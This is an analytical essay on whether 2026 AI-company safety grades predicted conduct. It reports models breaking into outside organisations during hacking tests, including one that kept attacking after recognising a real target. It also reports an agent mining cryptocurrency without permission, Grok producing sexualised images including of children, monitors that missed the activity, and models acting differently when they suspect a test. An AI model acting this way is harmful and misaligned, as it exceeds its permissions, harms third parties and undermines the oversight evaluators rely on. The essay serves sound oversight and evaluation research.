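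Hugging Face found the break-in before OpenAI, the company responsible, did. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how its own staff and AI tools detected the intrusion, closed the weaknesses and removed the attacker. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *They said they would build AI safely. Then it went rogue* (2026) quotes an OpenAI engineer who admitted in a conference talk that staff hadn't realised the agents had got out a second time until Hugging Face went public. OpenAI (2026) wrote in its first statement that its security team had discovered the activity internally. That is compatible with the dates, since the alert did come from OpenAI's own systems, but the statement left out the signs from May and how late the alert was.

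OpenAI still deserves some credit for disclosure. Hugging Face did not know which model had attacked it, and OpenAI identified itself within a day of connecting its model to the attack. But OpenAI had reason to expect that others would find out, because Hugging Face had already gone to the police.

Before the incident, OpenAI already had automated monitors that read its models' written reasoning and flag dangerous plans. It used them on many of its largest training runs and on most of its staff's use of coding agents, but not on these tests. A rater who correctly credited OpenAI with a monitoring system would therefore still have misjudged the company's performance in this incident. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face, but that estimate is probably optimistic because the company used what it learned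 from the incident to improve the monitors.

OpenAI responded by locking away the model chiefly responsible and pausing reinforcement learning, a type of training, on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in late August. The company now requires monitoring for all training and testing in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. When the most serious alerts come in, staff are expected to stop the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI had loosened its written conditions for pausing, but it did pause part of its work, though only after an accident and while state attorneys general and members of Congress were demanding answers.

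OpenAI had struggled to act on an earlier warning. According to reports that the Future of Life Institute collected, 12 employees flagged a ChatGPT user's conversations as a sign of imminent danger to others and recommended telling the Canadian police. The company banned the account but did not contact the police. Eight months later, the user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge. OpenAI at first defended its decision, saying the account hadn't met its threshold of a credible or imminent plan. Its chief executive later apologised, and the company loosened its criteria for contacting the police.

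### One fault at four companies

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which its models had broken into the systems of real organisations, three in all. The earliest incidents dated from April. An outside firm, Irregular, supplied the test environments. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a setup mistake had left them with access.

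The three models involved behaved differently. Opus 4.7 worked out that its target was a real company but continued, and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of real data. Mythos 5 considered that it might be on the real internet, then reasoned its way back to believing that everything was simulated. The newest, a research model, stopped once it found evidence that its target was real. Anthropic says this may be a sign of progress but warns that three uncontrolled incidents can't establish it.

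Anthropic started its review on 23 July and stopped all its hacking tests the same day. It told Irregular and began contacting the three organisations on 27 July, then published its findings on 30 July. The company responded quickly but was very slow to detect the problem, having held the records for about three months. The two organisations it managed to reach hadn't noticed anything either.

Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values, because the models mostly believed they were in an exercise. This is reasonable for most of the runs but less convincing for Opus 4.7, which kept attacking after it had recognised that a system was real. Anthropic also contrasts its own "proactive review" with OpenAI's experience, though it acknowledges that its search began two days after OpenAI's announcement.

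Irregular's mistake affected other customers too. In *Addressing Recent Incidents*, Irregular acknowledges that it had unintentionally allowed internet access in some of its test environments and that some models then attacked real systems. Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, reports that Irregular told Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta about the breaches in late July, although Anthropic says it was the one that told Irregular. This allows an unusually clean comparison, because four graded companies learned of the same fault at about the same time and each had to decide when to tell the public.

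| Company | Winter grade for information sharing | Public disclosure | Time after the company knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A- | 30 July | 6 days |
| OpenAI | B | About 4 August | About a week |
| Meta | D- | 5 August | About a week |
| Google | C | 18 September | About seven weeks |

OpenAI published an account of the incidents at its outside testers, apparently around 4 August, when two testing organisations announced they had found more cases involving OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

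Meta disclosed the break-in on 5 August, according to Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026). Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* reported it from unnamed sources at about the same time, so it is unclear whether Meta would have disclosed it without press coverage. In a statement in The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), Meta attributed the model's internet access to a misconfiguration by Irregular. Anthropic had also described the mistake as partly its supplier's, but wrote that it was approaching the fixes as if the responsibility were its own.

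Google was the last to disclose. In *谷歌承认其AI模型在安全测试中侵入三家公司系统*, a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, 吴 (2026) writes that Google's Gemini model broke into three companies' systems in May and that Google knew by late July but disclosed nothing until journalists asked. Google says the model stopped when it found that it was inside real companies' systems and did no damage, so the company had no need to go public. It had made sure that the three companies knew and had changed its testing procedures with its partner. If that account is right, Google's incidents were milder than Anthropic's and telling only the affected companies is defensible, though it left everyone else with a false picture for seven weeks.

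The order of disclosure matches the grades except that Meta and Google swapped places, which gives a rank correlation of 0.8. Four of the 24 possible orders would match the grades at least this well, so a match this close would happen by chance one time in six. This is the most encouraging result for the grades in this set of events, but disclosure is also where a match is most expected, since companies that habitually publish are likely to keep publishing.

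### Grok's images and the June order

xAI was the only company to get an F for current harms in the winter edition, as the Future of Life Institute's scorecard shows. Around the turn of the year its chatbot Grok, which is built into the social network X, began producing sexualised pictures of real people in enormous numbers. The summer edition collects the estimates. One count found about 6,700 suggestive or "nudifying" images an hour over a single day. Researchers estimated about three million sexualised images in less than two weeks, some 23,000 of which depicted children.

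On 4 January 2026 the company warned users that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. Eleven days later it announced technical measures to stop the Grok account on X from editing images of real people to show them in revealing clothing. Journalists then found that people could still make such images in the separate Grok app and post them on X.

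In this case xAI, the company with the lowest grade, also behaved worst, in both prevention and response. But a grader choosing one of the eight companies at random would have had a one-in-eight chance of picking xAI. The seven indicators behind the F included general safety tests, watermarks, privacy and protection against users who retrain a model, but none dealt specifically with sexual images. The panel may have correctly sensed that xAI was careless, or it may have picked the right company for unrelated reasons.

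Anthropic restricted access to its Mythos model because of the model's hacking skills, then publicly released Fable 5, a successor with more safeguards. In June, within days of that release, the US Commerce Department cited national security and ordered Fable 5 suspended under export-control rules, according to the Future of Life Institute.

Anthropic complied. When Fable 5 returned around the start of July, the company announced it was working with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and others on a standard way to measure how much harm a user could do after bypassing a model's safeguards, according to Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026).

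Anthropic's compliance is weak evidence for or against its grade, because almost any company would have obeyed an order with the force of law. The release is more informative, but it is open to interpretation. If the government was right about the danger, Anthropic, the top-graded company, had released a model too early, but its judgement may have been fine if the government was too cautious. The government later restricted OpenAI's Sol model too. Governments are unlikely to issue such orders about weak models, so only companies near the front of the field are likely to face this test.

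### Grades against conduct

This table sets the winter scores beside the main events. Some of the pledge changes may be older than the grades.

| Company | Winter score | Prevention | Detection | Disclosure | Response | Pledge to pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | Models broke into three organisations | After about three months, in its own review | 6 days | Stopped hacking tests at once | Weakened |
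| OpenAI | 2.31 | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Nine days after the break-in began, nearly eight weeks after the first signs | 2 days | Paused some training, extended monitoring | Weakened |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | Model broke into three companies | After about two months | About seven weeks, after press questions | Changed tests with its partner | Effectively voided |
| xAI | 1.17 | Grok produced sexualised images on a huge scale | Outsiders documented it | Already public | Blamed users, then a partial block | None that bound it |
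| Z.ai | 1.12 | No comparable incident known | – | – | – | No framework |
| Meta | 1.10 | Model broke into one company | By late July | About a week | Announced an investigation | Weakened |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | No comparable incident known | – | – | – | No framework |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | Agent mined cryptocurrency without permission | Its firewall caught it | In its own research paper | Reviewers thought it handled the matter properly | No framework |

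The companies' grades matched their relative performance reasonably well on disclosure, and on response if one compares the top two companies with xAI. The grades did not match performance on prevention or pledges. Detection showed no clear pattern, since the best-graded company took about three months to notice that its models had attacked real organisations.

Alibaba Cloud had the lowest score of the eight, yet it reported its agent's misbehavior in a research paper in 2025, before any of the leading companies had disclosed a break-in by their models during testing. One paper by a research team is weak evidence of a company's general openness, but someone relying strictly on the grades would not have expected this disclosure.

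The result also depends on which events are counted. Lawsuits over suicides would count against OpenAI and Google, while Anthropic would do worse if the list included press reports that the US military may have used Claude in choosing targets for a strike that hit an Iranian school. Anthropic has neither confirmed nor denied involvement. Nobody chose a list of outcomes in November 2025, so anyone who writes one now already knows which companies it favours.

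### Exposure and detection bias

The record is misleading, as a simple calculation shows. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have each confirmed that one of their models broke into an outside organisation in 2026. Their winter scores average 2.04, while those of the other four companies average 1.07. If companies with a confirmed break-in are coded 1 and the rest 0, the correlation with winter scores is +0.76, so companies with better grades were more likely to have confirmed a break-in.

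Exposure and detection bias, which also distorted the first comparisons of preparedness scores with COVID-19 deaths, probably explain much of the +0.76.

A model has to be good at hacking before it can break into anything, and the companies with the best grades also build some of the most capable models. They also test those models' hacking skills heavily, which creates more chances for an accident. The British government's AI Security Institute reports 19 more actions by OpenAI and Anthropic models in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). A weaker model might have stayed inside the same test environments because it lacked the skill to break out.

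Detection bias also affects these comparisons, because a company that keeps no records, or never searches them, has no incidents to disclose. Anthropic found its six runs because it searched 141,006. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) describes Google as one of the few leading companies that hadn't disclosed a security lapse before September. A researcher who made the table above in early September would have given Google a clean record, even though the break-ins had happened in May.

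A count of known incidents would also tend to favour companies that publish their model weights, because when a user runs a model on private computers, its developer may never learn what it did. Hugging Face's investigators couldn't tell whether their attacker was using a commercial model or one with freely available weights. If the weights were freely available, probably no developer could have come forward. The grades may instead put these companies at a disadvantage. Axios quotes Mistral's objection that the index penalises open models, whose users can add the safety controls they need.

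An invented example shows how the two problems combine. Company J has a high grade and K a low one.

| | Company J | Company K |
|---|---|---|
| Test runs with a model capable of breaking out | 100,000 | 20,000 |
| Actual break-ins | 10 | 5 |
| Share of runs that the company reviews | 90% | 20% |
| Break-ins that it finds and reports | 9 | 1 |
| Actual break-ins per 10,000 runs | 1 | 2.5 |

J reports nine times as many break-ins as K, but break-ins were two and a half times as frequent in the test runs K reviewed. J found 9 in the 90,000 runs it reviewed, or 1 per 10,000, while K found 1 in 4,000, or 2.5 per 10,000. Dividing by all runs, including those nobody reviewed, would wrongly make J's rate look higher, at 0.9 per 10,000 compared with K's 0.5. To compare the two companies, a researcher would need to know how many runs each had reviewed.

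Anthropic reported that its own search found six runs out of 141,006, or about one in 23,500. If every company published both the count and the total, researchers could at least start to correct for differences in detection, as they did with pandemic deaths, though differences in what the models can do would remain.

The summer 2026 grades partly reflect the companies' incidents, so they can't replace the winter grades here. For example, the panel already knew what had happened with Grok when it gave xAI another F for current harms. The summer grades could still be tested as predictions of what companies did after 3 June, the cutoff for that edition's evidence.

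### How many companies a test would need

Even perfect records would leave too few companies. To test whether a correlation r across n companies could be due to chance, statisticians convert it into a quantity called t:

t = r√(n − 2) / √(1 − r²)

With the nine companies in the summer edition, t has to exceed 2.365 for a result to be significant at the 5% level. Turning the formula round gives the smallest correlation that passes:

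r = 2.365 / √(2.365² + 7) = 2.365 / 3.549 = 0.67

With the eight companies in the winter edition, a correlation must be at least 0.71 in size to be statistically significant at the 5% level. For the pandemic index, the strongest plausible correlation was 0.39 in size, after researchers corrected the deaths for undercounting and age. If AI grades predicted companies' behavior under pressure equally well, a study of nine companies would usually fail to detect the relationship.

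The number of companies needed depends on how sure one wants to be of detecting a real link. Researchers often aim for 80% power, meaning that a study would find a real link four times out of five. The usual approximation first converts r to a quantity that behaves more like a bell curve:

z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)) = ½ ln(1.39 / 0.61) = 0.412

The number of companies is then

n = ((1.96 + 0.84) / z)² + 3 = (2.80 / 0.412)² + 3 ≈ 49

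where 1.96 comes from the 5% threshold and 0.84 from the 80% power. Only 20 companies have even signed the Seoul commitments, so there aren't 49 frontier companies to study. By the same approximation, a study of nine would detect a correlation of 0.39 only about 17% of the time. When it did find something significant, the correlation would have to be at least 0.67, so the study would exaggerate the true link by more than 70%.

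Waiting for more editions of the index has limited value because the same companies appear each time with similar grades. Five editions covering nine companies therefore provide far fewer than 45 separate cases. The formulas also assume that the companies' results are independent, but one testing firm's mistake contributed to break-ins at all four companies that got a 1.

This is also why the backwards correlation of +0.76 deserves little weight, although it passes the 0.71 threshold. The t formula suits measurements better than yes-or-no outcomes. There are 70 ways to choose four companies out of eight, and three of them give a combined score at least as high as that of the four companies that had break-ins. Counting equally extreme results in the opposite direction, a result this extreme would occur by chance about 9% of the time. Even a significant result would still be affected by the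 shared cause and the two biases.

### Did the grades fail?

Anthropic and OpenAI had the best grades, a C+ each, but they let their models attack outsiders and, like Google DeepMind and Meta, weakened their pledges. Anyone who took the C+ to mean that either company had its models under control would have been badly misled, so one can conclude that the grades failed. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer, thinks that OpenAI and Anthropic move too fast to do things well. If she is right, competition affected their conduct more than anything the graders measured.

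The other reading is that these events can't test the ranking. There were only eight companies, they differed too much in what they built and how hard they looked for problems, and several of the accidents shared a cause. This reading is much stronger for the ranking as a whole. Nothing in the record shows that DeepSeek would have contained a model as capable as OpenAI's, or that xAI would have reported a break-in within a week.

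But if the events of 2026 are too few and too hard to disentangle to count against the grades, then xAI's F and the order in which companies disclosed Irregular's mistake can't count for much in favour of them either. And no foreseeable number of companies would be enough to validate the ranking as researchers validated bank ratings, so it may never be possible to check it that way. That is a reason to trust the grades less, even if nobody has shown them to be wrong.

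Single cases can support some narrower claims, even without a correlation. One counterexample is enough to show that a high grade does not guarantee containment, and Anthropic's change of policy shows that a published pledge to pause may not last.

The panel's low grades seem to have held up better than its ranking. In the winter, it gave every company a D or an F for existential safety, a domain that includes how companies monitor and control models during internal use. In the summer edition, which used evidence from before the break-in at Hugging Face, the panel warned that companies were paying too little attention to the risks of models they use internally. It urged OpenAI to assess those risks before broad internal use instead of afterwards. OpenAI never planned to release the model chiefly responsible for the break-in. The summer warning was the closest the index came to a successful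 prediction, though it concerned staff using models in their work and the break-in happened during a test. The winter grades would have looked right whichever company had an accident, because they were low for every company. A warning that OpenAI's monitors weren't running on its hacking tests would have been more useful, but nobody could have learned that from the company's published documents.

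## Testing how an AI company operates instead of reading its documents

Someone working inside OpenAI could have found out about the unmonitored hacking tests by asking. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside evaluators work inside their companies, and six companies promised the White House they would hire auditors. These arrangements allow operational tests, which are exercises, inspections or simulated attacks that show how an organisation acts.

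### From testing models to inspecting companies

Outsiders used to mainly test models that companies were about to release. OpenAI has supported such tests since GPT-4. In September 2026, METR (2026) assessed how well Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 could do AI research. Anthropic gave METR remote access to the model for ten business days, but most of the evidence came from Anthropic, which provided scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. Anthropic could then edit METR's summary, although METR approved the final text.

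Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests like this miss a lot. A model can do harm while only the company's own staff are using it, long before release. The danger also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model. Apollo, which tests models for deception, wants to be an embedded evaluator and so has an interest in the argument. But its main example is a good one, because the break-in at Hugging Face happened during development and no test of a finished product would have caught it.

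METR had already tried to assess companies instead of single models. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, including the models' unedited reasoning. The assessment ended on 16 March, and the earliest break-in that Anthropic later found in its records dates from April. Bank examinations also went out of date within months, which is a reason to keep evaluators in place permanently.

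### What the evaluators may see and publish

On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access". It also works with SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators. On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

Apollo will look for signs that models work covertly against their developers, and check whether OpenAI would notice. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, will review how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and manipulation. METR plans to search the records of OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run for bad behaviour that the company's tests and monitors missed. Goodfire will analyse what happens inside the models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares Goodfire's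 role to contract work.

| Arrangement | People and time | Access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR on Mythos 5.1 | Ten business days | One model, remotely, plus information from Anthropic | Anthropic could edit the text |
| METR inside Anthropic | Six people, ongoing | Internal tools, company equipment and workspace | No veto, but Anthropic can require some redactions |
| Apollo inside OpenAI | Six people, four months | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems and staff | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information |
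| Transluce inside OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | A handful of models, selected tests and past transcripts | The same, and nothing about models used only internally |

The details of METR's placement at Anthropic come from *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) and *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026).

The last restriction in the table is serious because Transluce could not tell the public if it found a fault in a model like the one that broke into Hugging Face. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that an unredacted report will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so somebody above the research staff would at least learn of the fault.

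Apollo can publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer mentions over lunch that nobody monitors a certain kind of test, Apollo must find evidence in the records or ask the company to confirm it before publishing. The rule is sensible because the engineer may be wrong, but it limits the use of casual remarks, which are one of the main advantages of working in the building. Apollo may still report that OpenAI refused to confirm something.

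OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September to match Anthropic's employee-level access. Mowshowitz welcomes the four agreements but thinks they fall short of that pledge. Transluce likewise calls its own pilot "not comparable" to such access. In early December Apollo said that OpenAI had narrowed Apollo's pilot too, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Researchers from a group called Nightingale warned that the limits could leave Apollo without a definite answer.

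### What METR learned about Anthropic's research

The most substantial published result of inside access is METR's estimate of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. The team studied benchmark results, computing power, staff numbers and surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR took no payment. The work began two months before the October announcement, and METR did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026).

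METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR's main measure, a combined score from many benchmarks, had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Alternative analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up.

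Anthropic had already acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI in its public August risk report, but put it below a factor of two. METR could also read the private version, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how the two differed. In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and thought that figure more likely too high than too low, but said it was plausible that the company's overall speed-up had passed two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

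The public sentence may have been literally true, since 1.97 is less than 2. But it would have led most readers to underestimate the figure, and a rater who relied on it would have had no way to know. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. This matters a great deal because a safety framework's rules apply only once somebody decides that a model has reached a threshold.

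In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic relied partly on a small survey of its staff to argue that its models could not automate research. In an earlier review, METR (2026) found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no", and judged the report's evidence inadequate. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because of evidence that appeared later, including its own tests.

Readers can't check most of the acceleration finding for themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR was able to disclose the redactions and list important evidence it had to leave out. The public therefore has to trust METR's judgement, which is better than having to trust Anthropic's.

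All this concerns whether Anthropic described its research accurately. It is little evidence of what the company would do in an emergency. METR has come closer to testing that by simulating attacks on the systems that OpenAI and Anthropic use to monitor their own agents.

### The auditors due by 31 December

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026, included a pledge to work with outside auditors or evaluators but set no dates. In December the signatories (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) agreed to some. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, lists them:

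| Deadline | What each company has promised |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Appoint an auditor from outside |
| 31 December 2026 | Publish a schedule for introducing technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Bring in minimum standards of its own for the controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to have an independent committee of its board check that it is complying |

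These are still only voluntary promises, with no deadline for the auditors to finish their work. A company could keep its promise to hire an auditor by signing a contract on December 31, a month before it had any standards for the auditor to check.

AI companies also write the standards they are audited against. European supervisors set the capital threshold that banks had to meet in a stress test, but an auditor might find that an AI company follows its own rules even if those rules are lax. And if the companies choose and pay their auditors, they will repeat the arrangement that produced so many false results in Gujarat.

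OpenAI says its embedded assessments are part of keeping its promise under the accord, and Anthropic mentions the accord in its announcement about METR, so both companies may think they have already hired their auditors. Hiring a serious auditor would be a bigger change for companies like Nvidia and SpaceX, which have announced no comparable arrangement.

### Drills and reporting deadlines

Crisis exercises for AI have produced little that a rater could use. In 2024 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) ran two tabletop exercises in which officials and company staff talked through an AI security incident. In January 2025 it published a playbook on how companies and the government should share information, but no results for individual companies. As with Exercise Cygnus, the useful facts would be how long each step took and which problems remained a year later.

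Testers could hold a company to its own rules, such as OpenAI's new 30-minute limit for dealing with its most serious alerts. An outsider could set off such an alert late on a Saturday, without warning, and time the response. This would test whether the alert reaches someone with the authority to stop the work, which is where OpenAI failed in July. No company has published the result of a drill like this.

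Laws on incident reporting could supply times from real events:

| Rule | Time allowed for a report | Force |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury | Law since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours | Law, from January 2027 |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | 2 to 15 days for a first report, depending on the harm | Voluntary; the AI Act itself requires reports "without undue delay" |

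These deadlines correspond to the notification step of the 7-1-7 target for outbreaks, but not the detection step. The time starts when a company learns of an incident, so a company that takes three months to notice a break-in can still report it on time. A California report must include the date of the incident, which would let officials calculate the full delay. But the law exempts the reports from public records requests, and the state will publish only anonymous totals, so outsiders won't be able to compare companies unless that changes.

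The definitions are also narrow. California's law mainly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic harm, along with models that deceive their developers outside a test in ways that make a catastrophe more likely. Most of the break-ins of 2026 happened during tests and injured nobody, so they may not have met those definitions. A regulator that wants to measure response times would do better to collect reports of small incidents too, as health ministries do with small outbreaks, because small incidents are more common and companies have less reason to hide them.

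### Objections to testing from the inside

A company that knows it is being tested can put its best engineers on duty for the drill. Unannounced tests help, and so do old records, because nobody wrote them with an inspector in mind. Transluce will get transcripts from earlier training and testing, and METR is to get monitoring records from a large training run. But the company decides which records to hand over, so the evaluators need to choose their own samples.

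The models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. According to OpenAI, this awareness has changed the results of some alignment tests, and reasoning about being tested became more common during the training of o3 and later models.

How much this weakens a test depends on how often the model also suspects a test during ordinary work. Suppose a model suspects it is being tested in 90% of evaluations. If it also suspects this in 90% of its ordinary work, it can't tell tests from real use, and its behaviour in tests may be a fair guide to its behaviour elsewhere. If it suspects this in only 5% of its ordinary work, good test results are very weak evidence of how it behaves in real use. A model can also mistake real use for a test, as Anthropic's Mythos 5 did in one of the 2026 break-ins.

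Evaluators have two ways around the problem. They can study what models did in ordinary internal use, which Apollo intends to do. They can also test the company's defences, rather than what the model would do unprompted, by telling an agent to misbehave and checking whether anyone catches it. This works even if the agent can tell it is being tested, as long as the staff and monitors can't. It can show that a company would catch a particular kind of misbehaviour, but not that a model would never try a different kind.

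A third objection is that evaluators depend on the companies they evaluate. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not, because it is too small, too close to Anthropic socially and has no authority that Anthropic can't take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges thinks the independence rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR. At OpenAI, Transluce needs the company's approval for its staff and for any further access.

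METR's November review is some evidence against this. Two months after Gyges wrote, METR said publicly that Anthropic had plausibly crossed a warning threshold, which an evaluator worried about losing its role might have left out. But we can't tell from one critical report what evaluators hold back, and METR still has no power to make Anthropic do anything. Such power would not solve the whole problem either, since bank supervisors had it over Silicon Valley Bank and hesitated to use it.

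The best protection is probably to publish as much evidence as possible. Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that outsiders can judge an evaluator only if they can see what it relied on. Otherwise a company could hire a friendly evaluator and nobody would notice. Cotra also doubts that there is much to audit yet, because companies' safety claims are too vague to prove or disprove. Transluce plans to publish every request for access and whether OpenAI granted it, which is an easy way to expose pressure even where the findings must stay secret.

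Finally, a drill may not resemble the real crisis, as Britain found after rehearsing for influenza. A company that practises stopping one runaway agent may be unable to stop a thousand that coordinate. But most emergencies require raising an alarm, finding the person in charge and shutting something down. A company that can't do these things in a simple drill is unlikely to manage them in a harder emergency, so failing a drill is more informative than passing one.

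### A rating that could turn out to be wrong

None of the AI ratings described so far includes a probability. A company graded C+ could have a good year or a disaster, so no event can show that the grade was wrong. To make a rating testable, its publisher would have to write down in advance the event being predicted, the dates, a probability for each company and a rule for deciding whether the event happened.

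Drills are a good way to test a rater's predictions because every company can face the same one. In a hypothetical example, a rater estimates the probability that each of five companies will pass a drill and deposits the estimates with a third party on 1 March 2027. Between 1 April and 30 June, an outside team runs one unannounced drill at each company, in which an agent starts copying a marked but harmless file to an outside server. A company passes if its staff stop the agent within 30 minutes of the first copy. Refusing the drill counts as failing it.

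The rater's forecasts can then get a Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts:

B = (1/n) × Σ(pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here n is the number of forecasts, pᵢ is the probability that company i passes, and oᵢ is 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who is certain and wrong every time scores 1.

| Company | Probability of passing | Result | Squared gap |
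|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.9 | Passed | 0.01 |
| Q | 0.7 | Passed | 0.09 |
| R | 0.6 | Failed | 0.36 |
| S | 0.3 | Failed | 0.09 |
| T | 0.2 | Failed | 0.04 |
| Average | 0.54 | | 0.118 |

The rater scored 0.118, whereas giving every company the rater's average probability of 0.54 would have scored 0.26. Both sets of probabilities are equally optimistic on average, so the improvement comes from telling the companies apart. If P had failed and R had passed, the rater would have scored 0.238, barely better than giving every company the same probability.

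Raters also get the best average score by giving their honest estimate. Suppose a company has a 70% chance of passing. A rater who gives 0.7 will score 0.21 on average (0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49), while one who exaggerates to 0.9 or hedges to 0.5 will average a worse 0.25.

Five results could still be luck. If the five probabilities are exactly right, the correlation between probability and result over many drills is about 0.52. A test with 80% power would then need about 27 results, or six rounds of drills, by the approximation used earlier for AI companies. Detecting a correlation as weak as the pandemic index's would take 49 results. Six drills at each of nine companies would produce 54.

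Those 54 results would provide less evidence than 54 independent ones, because a company with a broken procedure will keep failing until it fixes the procedure, and a company that has just failed will prepare for the next drill. The rater should make new forecasts before each round, and the third party should keep them sealed until the drills are over, because a company that sees a forecast of 0.2 may fix the problem. That would be good for safety but ruin the test, much as the banks' €50 billion of new capital complicated the 2011 stress test.

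It would also be important to decide in advance what counts as failure for the rater. One possible rule is that the rater withdraws the ranking if, after six rounds, the forecasts score no better than giving every company the same probability.

For real incidents, the question should be conditional: if a company learns in 2027 that one of its models entered an outside organisation's systems without permission, will it tell the public within 14 days? The question is void for companies that discover nothing. Asking instead which companies will report a break-in would penalise those that search their records hardest. In 2026, three of the four companies affected by Irregular's mistake would have met the 14-day limit and Google would have missed it, so giving all four a probability of 0.75 would have scored 0.19. A rater could try to beat that score in 2027, though it isn't a fair benchmark,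 because whoever chose the limit already knew the 2026 results. If a rater's forecasts did well on drills and badly on real incidents, the drills would need to change before anyone relied on them.
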